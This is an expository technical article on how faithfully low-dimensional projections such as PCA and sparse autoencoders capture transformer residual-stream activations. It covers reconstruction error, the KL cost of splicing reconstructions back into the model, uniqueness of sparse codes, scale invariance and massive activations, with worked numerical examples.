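# Fidelity of low-dimensional projections of transformer residual streams

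## The residual stream and what it means to project it

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemma are transformers, neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer changes a little. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position an activation.

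Interpretability is the study of what a network computes, based on its internals. Much of it involves describing activations in simpler terms, such as ten coordinates instead of five thousand, or a few dozen named components. Any such description leaves something out. A description's fidelity depends on whether the missing part matters, which in turn depends largely on what the description is for.

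### A sum that every layer adds to

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part takes the current activation as input and adds its output to it. With h for the activation that enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

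h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. (Attention also draws on the activations at other positions.) Follow the additions through the whole network and the activation at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

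The residual stream has to be wide because it carries everything that passes between layers. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 5,376 dimensions and 60 layers for Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 21,504 hidden units in each MLP. By the middle of that model, about 645,000 hidden units have fed into the stream, or 120 per dimension. The stream therefore has far more dimensions than a person can easily read, but few for the amount of computation that passes through it.

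The 5,376 numbers in the residual stream have no particular meaning individually. If one rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but the numbers would be completely different. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives the individual units a special role. Anyone looking for meaningful quantities in the stream has to look for directions instead, and needs some method of finding them.

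Elhage and colleagues also say the stream has a "deeply linear structure". An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, disputes this, asking what exactly the stream is linear in. If one adds a vector v to the activation at some layer, the activation ten layers later does not simply shift by v, because every layer in between receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. The later activation is still a sum, but its terms have changed. The objection seems right. It implies that the architecture alone does not guarantee that a small error in an activation stays small by the time it reaches the output, so the effect of the error has to be measured.

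### Features as directions

Most methods for simplifying activations assume the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that language models represent features of their input linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature (for example, that the text is a question, or that it is about dogs) has its own direction Wᵢ, and an activation with several features present is the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text, as long as the step from features to activation is linear.

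Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream, from a strong form, in which all do. The weak form has decent support. Linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from an activation, succeed for a wide range of concepts, and adding a single direction to the stream often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week and the months, which models represent as points on circles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that capturing these requires a two-dimensional plane rather than a single direction.

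Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that earlier work often conflated two parts of the hypothesis. The first, linear representation, means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, means that for each feature there is a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a small error. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, and even when both hold, the direction along which a model stores a feature may not be the right one for reading it.

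If feature directions are all at right angles, the residual stream can hold no more features than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models store far more than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between features. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, because they then seldom interfere. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It began to store the extra features too, at oblique angles, when features were rarely present. The network needed a nonlinear function at the output to filter out the interference, and a purely linear version never stored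 the extra features.

Whether large language models also use superposition is less settled than people often assume. The usual evidence is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even when there are enough dimensions. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Projecting onto a fixed subspace

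Interpretability researchers often use "projection" loosely to mean replacing an activation with its description in any chosen set of directions. They call many of these projections "low-dimensional", a term that covers two quite different operations. One uses the same few directions for every token, while the other selects a few directions for each token from a very large collection.

Orthogonal projection is the strict version of keeping the same few. Choose k directions u₁, …, uₖ, each of length one and all at right angles. The projection of x is

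x̂ = (u₁·x)u₁ + … + (uₖ·x)uₖ

which is the point of the subspace nearest to x. The difference x − x̂, the leftover, lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to every chosen direction. By Pythagoras the squared lengths add up: |x|² = |x̂|² + |x − x̂|².

Projecting the activation x = (6, 3, 2) onto the first two axes gives (6, 3, 0) and leaves out (0, 0, 2). The squared length of x is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49 and that of the leftover is 4, so the projection loses 4/49, or about 8%, of the squared length. If the next token's activation is (0, 3, 5), the same projection gives (0, 3, 0) and loses 25/34, or about 74%, because this activation points mostly out of the plane.

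Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions from data. It subtracts the mean activation, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The top k directions give the smallest average squared leftover of any k-dimensional flat subspace. PCA works well when a few directions carry most of the variance. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found something like this in wide models, where the token embeddings and unembeddings, the vectors that enter and leave the stream, occupied a fairly small fraction of the dimensions.

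"Most variance" presupposes a way of measuring length. Yao and colleagues observe that PCA needs an inner product (a rule for lengths and angles), whereas taking the difference between two average activations does not. If we stretch the third axis in the worked example tenfold, x becomes (6, 3, 20), and the same projection now loses 400/445 of the squared length, or 90%. Rotating the stream does not cause this problem, because rotations preserve lengths. But using ordinary Euclidean length is still the analyst's choice, and a unit of length in one direction may affect the model's computation far more than a unit in another.

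### Rebuilding from a dictionary

If superposition is real, no small fixed subspace can represent the residual stream faithfully, because the active features change from token to token and together their directions span the whole space. The alternative is an overcomplete dictionary, a set of more directions than the space has dimensions. Many different combinations of these directions can then produce the same vector, and requiring a combination to use few directions narrows the options.

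Here is a dictionary of four directions for the same three-dimensional space, each of length one:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), c = (0, 3/5, 4/5), d = (0, 0, 1)

The dictionary scheme represents each activation as a sum of two dictionary directions with non-negative weights. For (6, 3, 2), the best pair is a and b, and the best weights give 2.8a + 4.8b = (6, 3.2, 1.6). The leftover is (0, −0.2, 0.4), with squared length 0.2, which is 0.4% of the total, compared with the 8% lost by the plane. For (0, 3, 5), the best pair is c and d, and 5c + d reconstructs it exactly. Both schemes use two numbers per activation, but in the dictionary scheme the two directions can also change between activations, and the choice of directions carries additional information.

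The dot products of x with a and b are 6 and 6.67, well above the weights of 2.8 and 4.8, because a and b overlap and each dot product includes part of the other vector's contribution. To get 2.8, we have to take the dot product of x with (1, −0.8, −0.4), a vector at right angles to b. This is a minimal example of the difference between storing and reading directions that Garg and colleagues describe.

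Finding the best recipe for every activation by search is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do it in one step. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the standard equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc with its offset b_enc, computes one number for each dictionary direction, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, giving f(x). The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction, a column of W_dec, by its entry in f(x), then adds up the results and its own offset b_dec. A direction together with its rule for being active is called a feature (Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent", to avoid assuming that the SAE has learned the model's own features). The number of nonzero entries in f(x) is the sparsity, L0. Training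 minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error plus a penalty on L0 or a substitute for it. Early SAEs penalised the total size of the entries in f(x) instead of their number, which also made the entries too small.

The separate encoder lets an SAE read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes. But each feature gets only one reading direction, and in the example above the right direction for a depends on whether a is paired with b. The weights can therefore be wrong even when the dictionary is perfect.

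The choice of σ affects what an SAE can find, so two SAEs with similar scores can find different things. A ReLU zeroes negative numbers, TopK zeroes all but the k largest, and JumpReLU zeroes anything below a learned threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and TopK are orthogonal projections, applied to the encoder's numbers rather than to the activation, and that every design builds in an assumption about how concepts lie in the space. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK gives every token the same number of active features, which works well for concepts of equal dimension but badly for mixtures of low- and high-dimensional ones.

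McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs on the newer Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features, and aimed for 10 to 150 active at a time. Each token's description is short, but the number of possible combinations is enormous, and over enough text the reconstructions can spread through the whole space. Each reconstruction lies in what *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls a sparse non-negative span, which is a cone. The set of all such points is not a subspace, because the sum of two of them usually needs more active features than the limit allows. The same is true of combinations of Jacobian-lens vectors. These form another dictionary, in which each direction belongs to one vocabulary token and reflects its average effect on the model's outputs.

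### Scoring the loss

The leftover of a single activation is x − x̂, whatever method produced x̂. The usual summary over many activations is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (mean of |x − x̂|²) / (mean of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time. This differs from the share of squared length computed earlier, because the yardstick is distance from the mean rather than from zero. Treat the two activations (6, 3, 2) and (0, 3, 5) as a whole dataset. Their mean is (3, 3, 3.5), and each lies at squared distance 11.25 from it. The four-direction dictionary leaves 0.2 and 0, for an FVU of about 0.01. The plane of the first two axes leaves 4 and 25, for an FVU of 1.29, worse than useless. Slide that plane up so that it passes through the mean, as PCA would, and the figure drops to 0.2. FVU has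 other problems, which show up once one compares scores across models and layers.

Lieberum and colleagues stress that FVU does not measure how an error affects the rest of the computation. Measuring that requires splicing, which means running the model with the activation replaced by its reconstruction and comparing the output with the original. One measure is the rise in the model's loss, which is its error at predicting the actual next token. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the spliced ones q, the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model originally gave two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and after splicing gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09 (with natural logarithms). KL compares the spliced model's predictions with the original's, regardless of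 whether either was right, so it registers changes that cancel out in the loss. McDougall and colleagues also use KL in training, fine-tuning some of their SAEs to keep both it and the squared reconstruction error low.

### Faithful in what sense

A projection has geometric fidelity if it preserves the distances, angles and shapes among the original activations. It has behavioural fidelity if splicing the projected activations back into the model preserves the model's outputs. Causal fidelity is the most demanding, because it requires coordinates that the model itself uses, so that changing one has the effect the interpretation predicts. In practice, a projection can have one kind of fidelity without another.

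In the last step of a transformer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier findings that some directions in the stream have little direct effect on these scores, even though they hold a substantial part of the stream's length. A projection that discarded these directions late in the network would badly distort distances but might not change the model's top choice of token. However, when Sun and colleagues removed some of them near the end of Gemma 2 2B, the model's predictions became more concentrated, and the effect shrank when the final rescaling step was held fixed. The model seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence.

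Reconstructions with the same FVU can also differ in how much they change the model's behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the separate outputs of attention and MLPs. FVU was roughly the same for all three, but splicing in the residual-stream reconstructions consistently raised the loss more. They conjecture that one MLP's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is small overall, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream.

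Causal fidelity can be missing even when the other two are perfect. If we run PCA on the stream and keep every component, the leftover is zero, all distances are preserved, and the spliced model's outputs are identical to the original's. This is not evidence that the model uses any particular component, since a random rotation would score just as well. A projection can also have causal fidelity but lack the other two. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in two language models pass information to each other, found that models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers then read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has just three dimensions. Projecting the whole stream onto them would badly distort both its geometry and the model's output, even though the model uses those dimensions.

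## What mathematics guarantees and what it does not

Some limits on projections follow from linear algebra alone and hold for any model. These limits mostly concern lengths and distances. Relating lengths and distances to a model's behavior requires further assumptions, which real models meet only partly.

### The best flat subspace

The Eckart–Young theorem sets a floor under the error of every linear method. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances of the activations along their d principal components. Subtract the mean, then apply any linear map whose outputs span at most k dimensions. The mean squared length of the leftover is at least

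λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … + λ_d

and PCA achieves exactly this.

The proof only needs to compare orthogonal projections, because the outputs of such a map lie in some k-dimensional subspace, and the nearest point of that subspace to any activation is the activation's orthogonal projection. Each projection keeps a share, between 0 and 1, of the variance along each principal component, and the shares add up to k. The total variance kept is therefore largest when the share is 1 for the k components with the most variance and 0 for the rest.

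This floor applies to any linear autoencoder, however it is trained. If the variance in Gemma 4 31B's 5,376-dimensional stream were equal in all directions, no linear method could keep more than 10% of it with 537 coordinates. A sparse autoencoder can do better because it is nonlinear. PCA is guaranteed to be optimal only for the activations used to compute the variances, and activations from other text may have different variances.

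PCA also preserves distances on average. For two activations x and y drawn independently at random, the squared distance |x − y|² is the sum of their squared deviations from the mean minus twice the dot product of those deviations. The dot product averages to zero, so the mean squared distance is twice the total variance. The same holds after projection, so the share of mean squared distance that survives equals the share of variance explained, and reporting both figures adds no information.

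Individual pairs can still collapse. Take four activations:

(10, 0.5), (10, −0.5), (−10, 0.5), (−10, −0.5)

The variances are 100 and 0.25, so keeping only the first coordinate explains 99.75% of the variance. The squared distances of the six pairs add up to 1,604 before the projection and 1,600 after it, so the projection also keeps 99.75% of the total squared distance. But in two of the six pairs, the two points now coincide. If the second coordinate recorded whether a sentence was negated, the projection has removed that information.

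The average loss limits how many pairs can be badly distorted. With 5% of the variance unexplained, at most one pair in ten can lose more than half of the *average* squared distance, since otherwise the total loss would exceed 5%. Pairs that start out much closer than average can lose all of their distance without breaking this limit, and they are often the interesting ones, such as two sentences that differ in a single word.

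### Keeping every distance

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers every pair. For n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map p into k dimensions such that

(1 − ε)|u − v|² ≤ |p(u) − p(v)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|u − v|²

for all pairs u, v, as long as

k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

This version of the formula comes from *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections*, in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. A random matrix works with good probability, so one can choose the map without looking at the data. The formula does not include the original number of dimensions.

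For 10,000 activations, roughly the number of tokens in a long magazine article, 4 ln(n) is 36.8. A tolerance of 10% makes the denominator 0.00467 and k about 7,900. This exceeds the width of Gemma 4 31B's stream, so the lemma guarantees no reduction at this tolerance. At 50%, the denominator is 0.0833 and k is about 440. Since ε applies to squared distances, a 10% tolerance allows a change of about 5% in length, while a 50% tolerance lets a distance shrink by 29% or grow by 22%. Increasing the number of activations to a million raises k only to about 11,800 at 10% tolerance and 660 at 50%.

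The bound has to cover the worst pair, and typical pairs are distorted less. scikit-learn tests it on 300 newsgroup posts with 130,107 word-based features each. For 300 points at 10% distortion, the formula requires about 4,900 dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the ratio of projected to original squared distance averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and with 300 dimensions the standard deviation was 0.17. A random projection of activations may well work better than the bound guarantees, but this has to be checked, because for some sets of points no map does much better than the lemma.

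How well a projection preserves distances is no evidence of how well it reconstructs the original vectors, or the reverse. A random 440-dimensional subspace of a 5,376-dimensional space captures about 8% of the variance on average. Multiplying the projected vectors by about 3.5 restores the distances between them, but the unscaled projection, used as a reconstruction, has an FVU of about 0.92, and splicing it into the model would remove most of the activation. PCA gives the best linear reconstruction but does not guarantee that the distance between any particular pair of vectors is preserved.

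### When a sparse description is unique

A dictionary can get below the linear floor, but it brings a different problem: the same activation may have several equally sparse descriptions. The four-direction dictionary from the previous section already shows this. Its directions were

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), c = (0, 3/5, 4/5), d = (0, 0, 1)

and the activation (6, 6, 8) has two exact descriptions:

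6a + 10c = (6, 0, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (6, 6, 8)

9b + 5d = (6, 6, 3) + (0, 0, 5) = (6, 6, 8)

Each uses two directions with positive weights, and they share no directions. If a model had stored a and c, an analyst who recovered b and d would have a perfect reconstruction but the wrong features. The penalty on the total size of the weights in early SAEs would favour b and d (14 against 16), regardless of which pair the model had stored.

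The theory of sparse representation gives conditions that rule this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different descriptions, each with at most k active directions, produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a dependence among at most 2k directions. This is impossible if 2k is less than the spark, so each activation has at most one description with fewer than spark/2 active directions. Any three of the four directions above are independent, so the spark is 4, which guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with a single active direction.

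Unfortunately the spark is "difficult to evaluate", as Shen, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*, put it. The usual substitute is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the link between them, spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ. This leads to the standard condition, which *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) derives as a special case of a broader result:

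k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, c and d have a cosine of 0.8, so k must be below 1.125.

Even an ideal large dictionary cannot do well by this standard. The Welch bound implies that p directions in n dimensions have a coherence of at least √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))). For a million directions in 5,376 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0136, so the condition covers at most 37 active directions. McDougall and colleagues aimed for 10 to 150 active directions in their SAEs, so the guarantee would not cover most of that range even if the million directions were spread as evenly as possible.

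Nothing forces the directions in a learned dictionary to be evenly spread. SAE training rewards low error and few active features, and neither goal prevents two directions from being nearly parallel. Jacobian-lens vectors are computed from the model's derivatives, so nobody sets the angles between them. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.50 among the lens vectors for twenty language names in Qwen3.6-27B. At least one pair must then have a cosine of 0.50 or more, so for any dictionary containing these vectors the condition covers only one active direction.

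A dictionary that fails the coherence condition may still give unique descriptions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is often very pessimistic. In the best case, according to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), any description with fewer than (n + 1)/2 active directions is unique. For a 5,376-dimensional stream, that would allow up to 2,688 active directions, compared with 37 from coherence. Where an actual SAE falls between these figures is an empirical question.

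All these conditions assume exact reconstruction, but in practice an SAE leaves some error, so any other description with an equally small error is also a candidate. The conditions also assume that the dictionary is known. Yao and colleagues point out that one can mix the dictionary directions with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights without changing the reconstruction. A penalty on the individual weights reduces this freedom, leaving only reorderings and sign changes, which never affect the penalty, but Yao and colleagues say that sparsity does not generally eliminate the ambiguity. A low error and a low L0 are therefore weak evidence that the coordinates are the ones the model uses.

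### From the leftover to the model's predictions

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering models by changing their activations, derives a formula that involves the model's output, unlike the results so far. Splicing changes the activation from x to x − δ, where δ is the leftover. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns a vector z into token scores. A token t whose row in that matrix is w_t gets a probability proportional to exp(w_t · z).

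The KL divergence between the original and the spliced predictions is zero when z does not change, and it is never negative. Zero is therefore its minimum, where its slope vanishes in every direction, so for a small change Δz the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ H Δz

Here H is the covariance matrix of the rows w_t, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero, and small errors hardly matter.

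The later layers carry the error from the activation to z. To first order they multiply it by the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the activation. Substituting gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀGu is the model's sensitivity to errors along u. The curvature of the later layers does not contribute at this order because it is multiplied by a slope of zero, but it matters for larger errors.

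Small errors therefore have little effect on the output, and halving an error cuts the KL divergence to roughly a quarter. In the earlier example, the model gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%. If an error moves them to 78% and 22%, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.00116, close to the exact value of 0.00119. For the larger shift to 60% and 40%, the formula gives 0.077 instead of 0.092. This checks only the output step, and the nonlinear layers in between add errors of their own. SAE leftovers are also not especially small. At an FVU of 0.1, a typical leftover is about a third as long as a typical activation's distance from the mean (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). For a real reconstruction, the formula is a guide to which errors matter, but measuring their actual effect requires splicing the reconstruction into the model.

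The formula does explain why variance can be a bad guide to importance. Suppose the activations vary in two directions, u and v, at right angles:

| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Mean KL if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 99 | 0.001 | ½ × 0.001 × 99 ≈ 0.05 |
| v | 1 | 1 | ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |

Dropping v loses 1% of the variance and costs ten times as much KL as dropping u, which loses 99%. A one-dimensional PCA keeps u, the wrong choice if one cares about predictions. (A KL of 0.5 is large enough to make the approximation doubtful, but dividing both variances by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.)

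If the sensitivities are known, the remedy is to multiply each coordinate by the square root of its sensitivity before running PCA. The variances become 0.099 for u and 1 for v, so PCA keeps v. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this gives the lowest second-order KL of any linear projection with the same number of dimensions, provided that one matrix G fits every token.

Real models have very uneven sensitivities. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly in GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, at four layers from the third to the eleventh. The eigenvalues of G, which are the sensitivities along its principal directions, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. The largest was around ten million times the smallest, so the second-order effects of two leftovers of equal length could differ by about that factor. The median effective rank, roughly the number of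 directions that carry most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was below 0.2% of 4,096, or about eight directions. Wang and colleagues calculated this within a 50-dimensional approximation of G, which capped it at 50, but eight is still well below that limit. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of which input tokens influence a prediction, provides similar evidence. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, a score based on the single most sensitive output direction worked nearly as well as one based on 256.

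The evidence does not show that a fixed eight-dimensional projection preserves the predictions of an 8B model. Each context has its own G, so a thousand contexts may have a thousand different sets of eight sensitive directions. G also covers only the next-token prediction that Wang and colleagues measured. Attention can carry an error to later positions, where it may affect predictions that this G does not cover.

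### Variance depends on the units

Any measurement of variance relies on the scale of the activations, and that scale is partly arbitrary. Mazaheri shows this for transformers that normalise the stream before each block reads it. Write o_ℓ for the activation after block ℓ:

o_ℓ = o_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(norm(o_{ℓ−1}))

The normalisation step removes the overall length of its input, so F_ℓ gives the same output for o_{ℓ−1} and 100 o_{ℓ−1}. For any positive numbers a_ℓ, we can therefore build a new network whose activation after block ℓ is a_ℓ o_ℓ. We multiply the starting vectors by a_0 and each block's output by a_{ℓ−1}, add that output to the stream, and multiply the sum by a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}. Every block still receives the same normalised input, and the final normalisation removes the last factor, so the new network computes the same function.

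Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards, and no token score changed by more than 0.000014. Mazaheri acknowledges that the rescaled network has a slightly different architecture, because an ordinary transformer has no place to multiply the whole stream by a number. The point still holds because the two networks compute the same function, so a quantity that differs between them is not a property of that function.

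Doubling the stream at one layer quadruples both the variance there and the squared length of any leftover. Comparing an SAE's raw squared errors at layers 10 and 40 is therefore meaningless. FVU within one layer does not change, because a_ℓ² appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The KL formula's value is also unchanged, since δ is multiplied by a_ℓ and G is divided by a_ℓ². A method that sums squared errors across layers gives more weight to layers with larger scales.

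The final vector z allows much more freedom. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that applying any invertible linear map to z and undoing it in the unembedding matrix leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so the training objective does not single out one version. In the two-direction example, stretching z by a factor of ten along v and shrinking the matching unembedding entries by the same factor does not change the model's predictions. But the variances are now 99 along u and 100 along v, so PCA switches from u to v. The sensitivity of v falls from 1 to 0.01, and its variance times its sensitivity is still 1.

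Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of description leave them unchanged. The table follows their classification and adds rows for FVU and for the KL divergence after splicing, assuming that the reconstruction changes along with the activation.

| Quantity | Rotation | Rescaling a whole layer | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the activations span | same | same | same |
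| KL after splicing | same | same | same |
| FVU, leading principal subspace | same | same | can change |
| Angles, nearest neighbours | same | same | can change |
| Distances, squared reconstruction error | same | can change | can change |

How much of this freedom a real model has varies by location. In the residual stream, each normalisation step divides by a Euclidean length, so stretching a single axis would generally change the function. Rotations and overall rescaling are harmless, so FVU within a layer is better justified there than at z. The problem is worse inside an attention head. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix without affecting the residual stream. Angles between keys are therefore properties of a particular set of weights, not of the function they compute.

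Yao and colleagues accept that researchers study one particular set of weights and can report its geometry as a fact about those weights. But they add that anyone who wants to draw a broader conclusion has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### Choosing an inner product

If Euclidean length is arbitrary at z, the meanings of words may supply a better measure. Park and colleagues base their causal inner product on this idea. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show that whether a word is English or French is separable from whether it refers to a man or a woman. English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

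To find one, Park and colleagues assume that learning one concept from a word picked at random from the vocabulary says nothing about a separable concept. Knowing that the word is French, for instance, should not help one guess whether it refers to a man. They then arrive at

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where u and v are directions in the space of unembedding vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of those vectors over the whole vocabulary, each token counting equally. This amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

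The assumptions do not fully determine the inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and requiring right angles between concepts fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, leaving d. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the remaining d and take the simplest option. They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and most of the exceptions made sense, such as overlaps among verb forms and among language pairs.

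In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) doubt that this orthogonality is informative, because they found it practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, and whitening by itself pushes vectors towards right angles. The theory predicts near-right angles, but one would see roughly the same angles if it were wrong. The overlaps between related concepts are better evidence, since chance does not produce them.

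There is also a case for plain Euclidean length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not favour any inner product. If so, Euclidean measurements could work reasonably well because of training, but how well would vary from model to model.

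The causal inner product is closely related to the KL formula. It is defined on unembedding vectors, and the corresponding squared length of a change Δz in the final vector is Δzᵀ Cov(γ) Δz. This is the same expression as Δzᵀ H Δz, except that H weights tokens by their predicted probabilities and Cov(γ) weights them equally, so the two are equal when every token has the same predicted probability. The causal inner product is therefore the same in every context, while H changes with the prediction and ignores differences among tokens with near-zero probability.

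Park and colleagues do not extend their inner product to intermediate layers, where most projections take place. The nearest equivalent there is G. Because G varies with context, an analyst who wants a single measure for a whole layer has to average it over some body of text, and the measure then depends on the text chosen.

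## Reconstruction scores on recorded activations

How well a flat subspace can reconstruct activations depends on how their variance is spread over principal components, and published measurements of that spread look inconsistent. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components explain 40–90% of the variance in streams of about 5,000 dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B fills nearly all of its 4,096 dimensions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single component holds 97% of the variance one layer later in the same model. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each group prepared its activations.

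### Principal components at different depths

The 40–90% figure comes from activations scaled to length one and pooled across all layers. It therefore includes the differences between layers and does not describe any single layer.

Wang, Ge and colleagues used the effective rank. They divide each singular value, which is proportional to the standard deviation along its component, by the sum of all the singular values, then compute the entropy of these shares and exponentiate it. The result equals the full number of dimensions if all components are equally strong, and 1 if a single component carries all the variance. It was about 90% of the dimensions for the residual stream, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. They also zeroed the stream and added components back, strongest first. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 96.9% of the dimensions (about 3,970).

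This evidence suggests that PCA hardly compresses the stream at all when outliers are excluded. Wang, Ge and colleagues first removed activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. These are very rare, but including them changes the result completely.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions, usually the first token of the text or a special marker that many models place before it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance to one layer, after which their direction stays stable. They seem to help attention heads have little effect when no earlier token is useful. A head's attention weights must still add up to one, but the head can put weight on the first token and copy almost nothing from it.

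Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that such a token forces a dominant direction. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the summed squared length of all the others, some direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, because the first token's own direction already does. In a text of 128 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, that is 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%. These lengths are measured from zero, but subtracting the mean barely changes the result here. To test the cause in Llama 3 8B, they removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token only. The variance no longer collapsed into one direction, and attention heads stopped concentrating on that token.

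The share of variance held by the first principal component (PC1) depends strongly on depth. In Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 21% after the second layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. Its share stays near 90% through the middle of the network, then falls to 45% after the eleventh layer and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share is 4–5% throughout, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

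Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, report that later layers of Llama 3.1 8B need fewer components than early ones. They recorded only the last token of each text, which avoids the first-token problem. However, they fitted one set of components to all layers together, so the components may fit later layers better simply because activations grow through the network.

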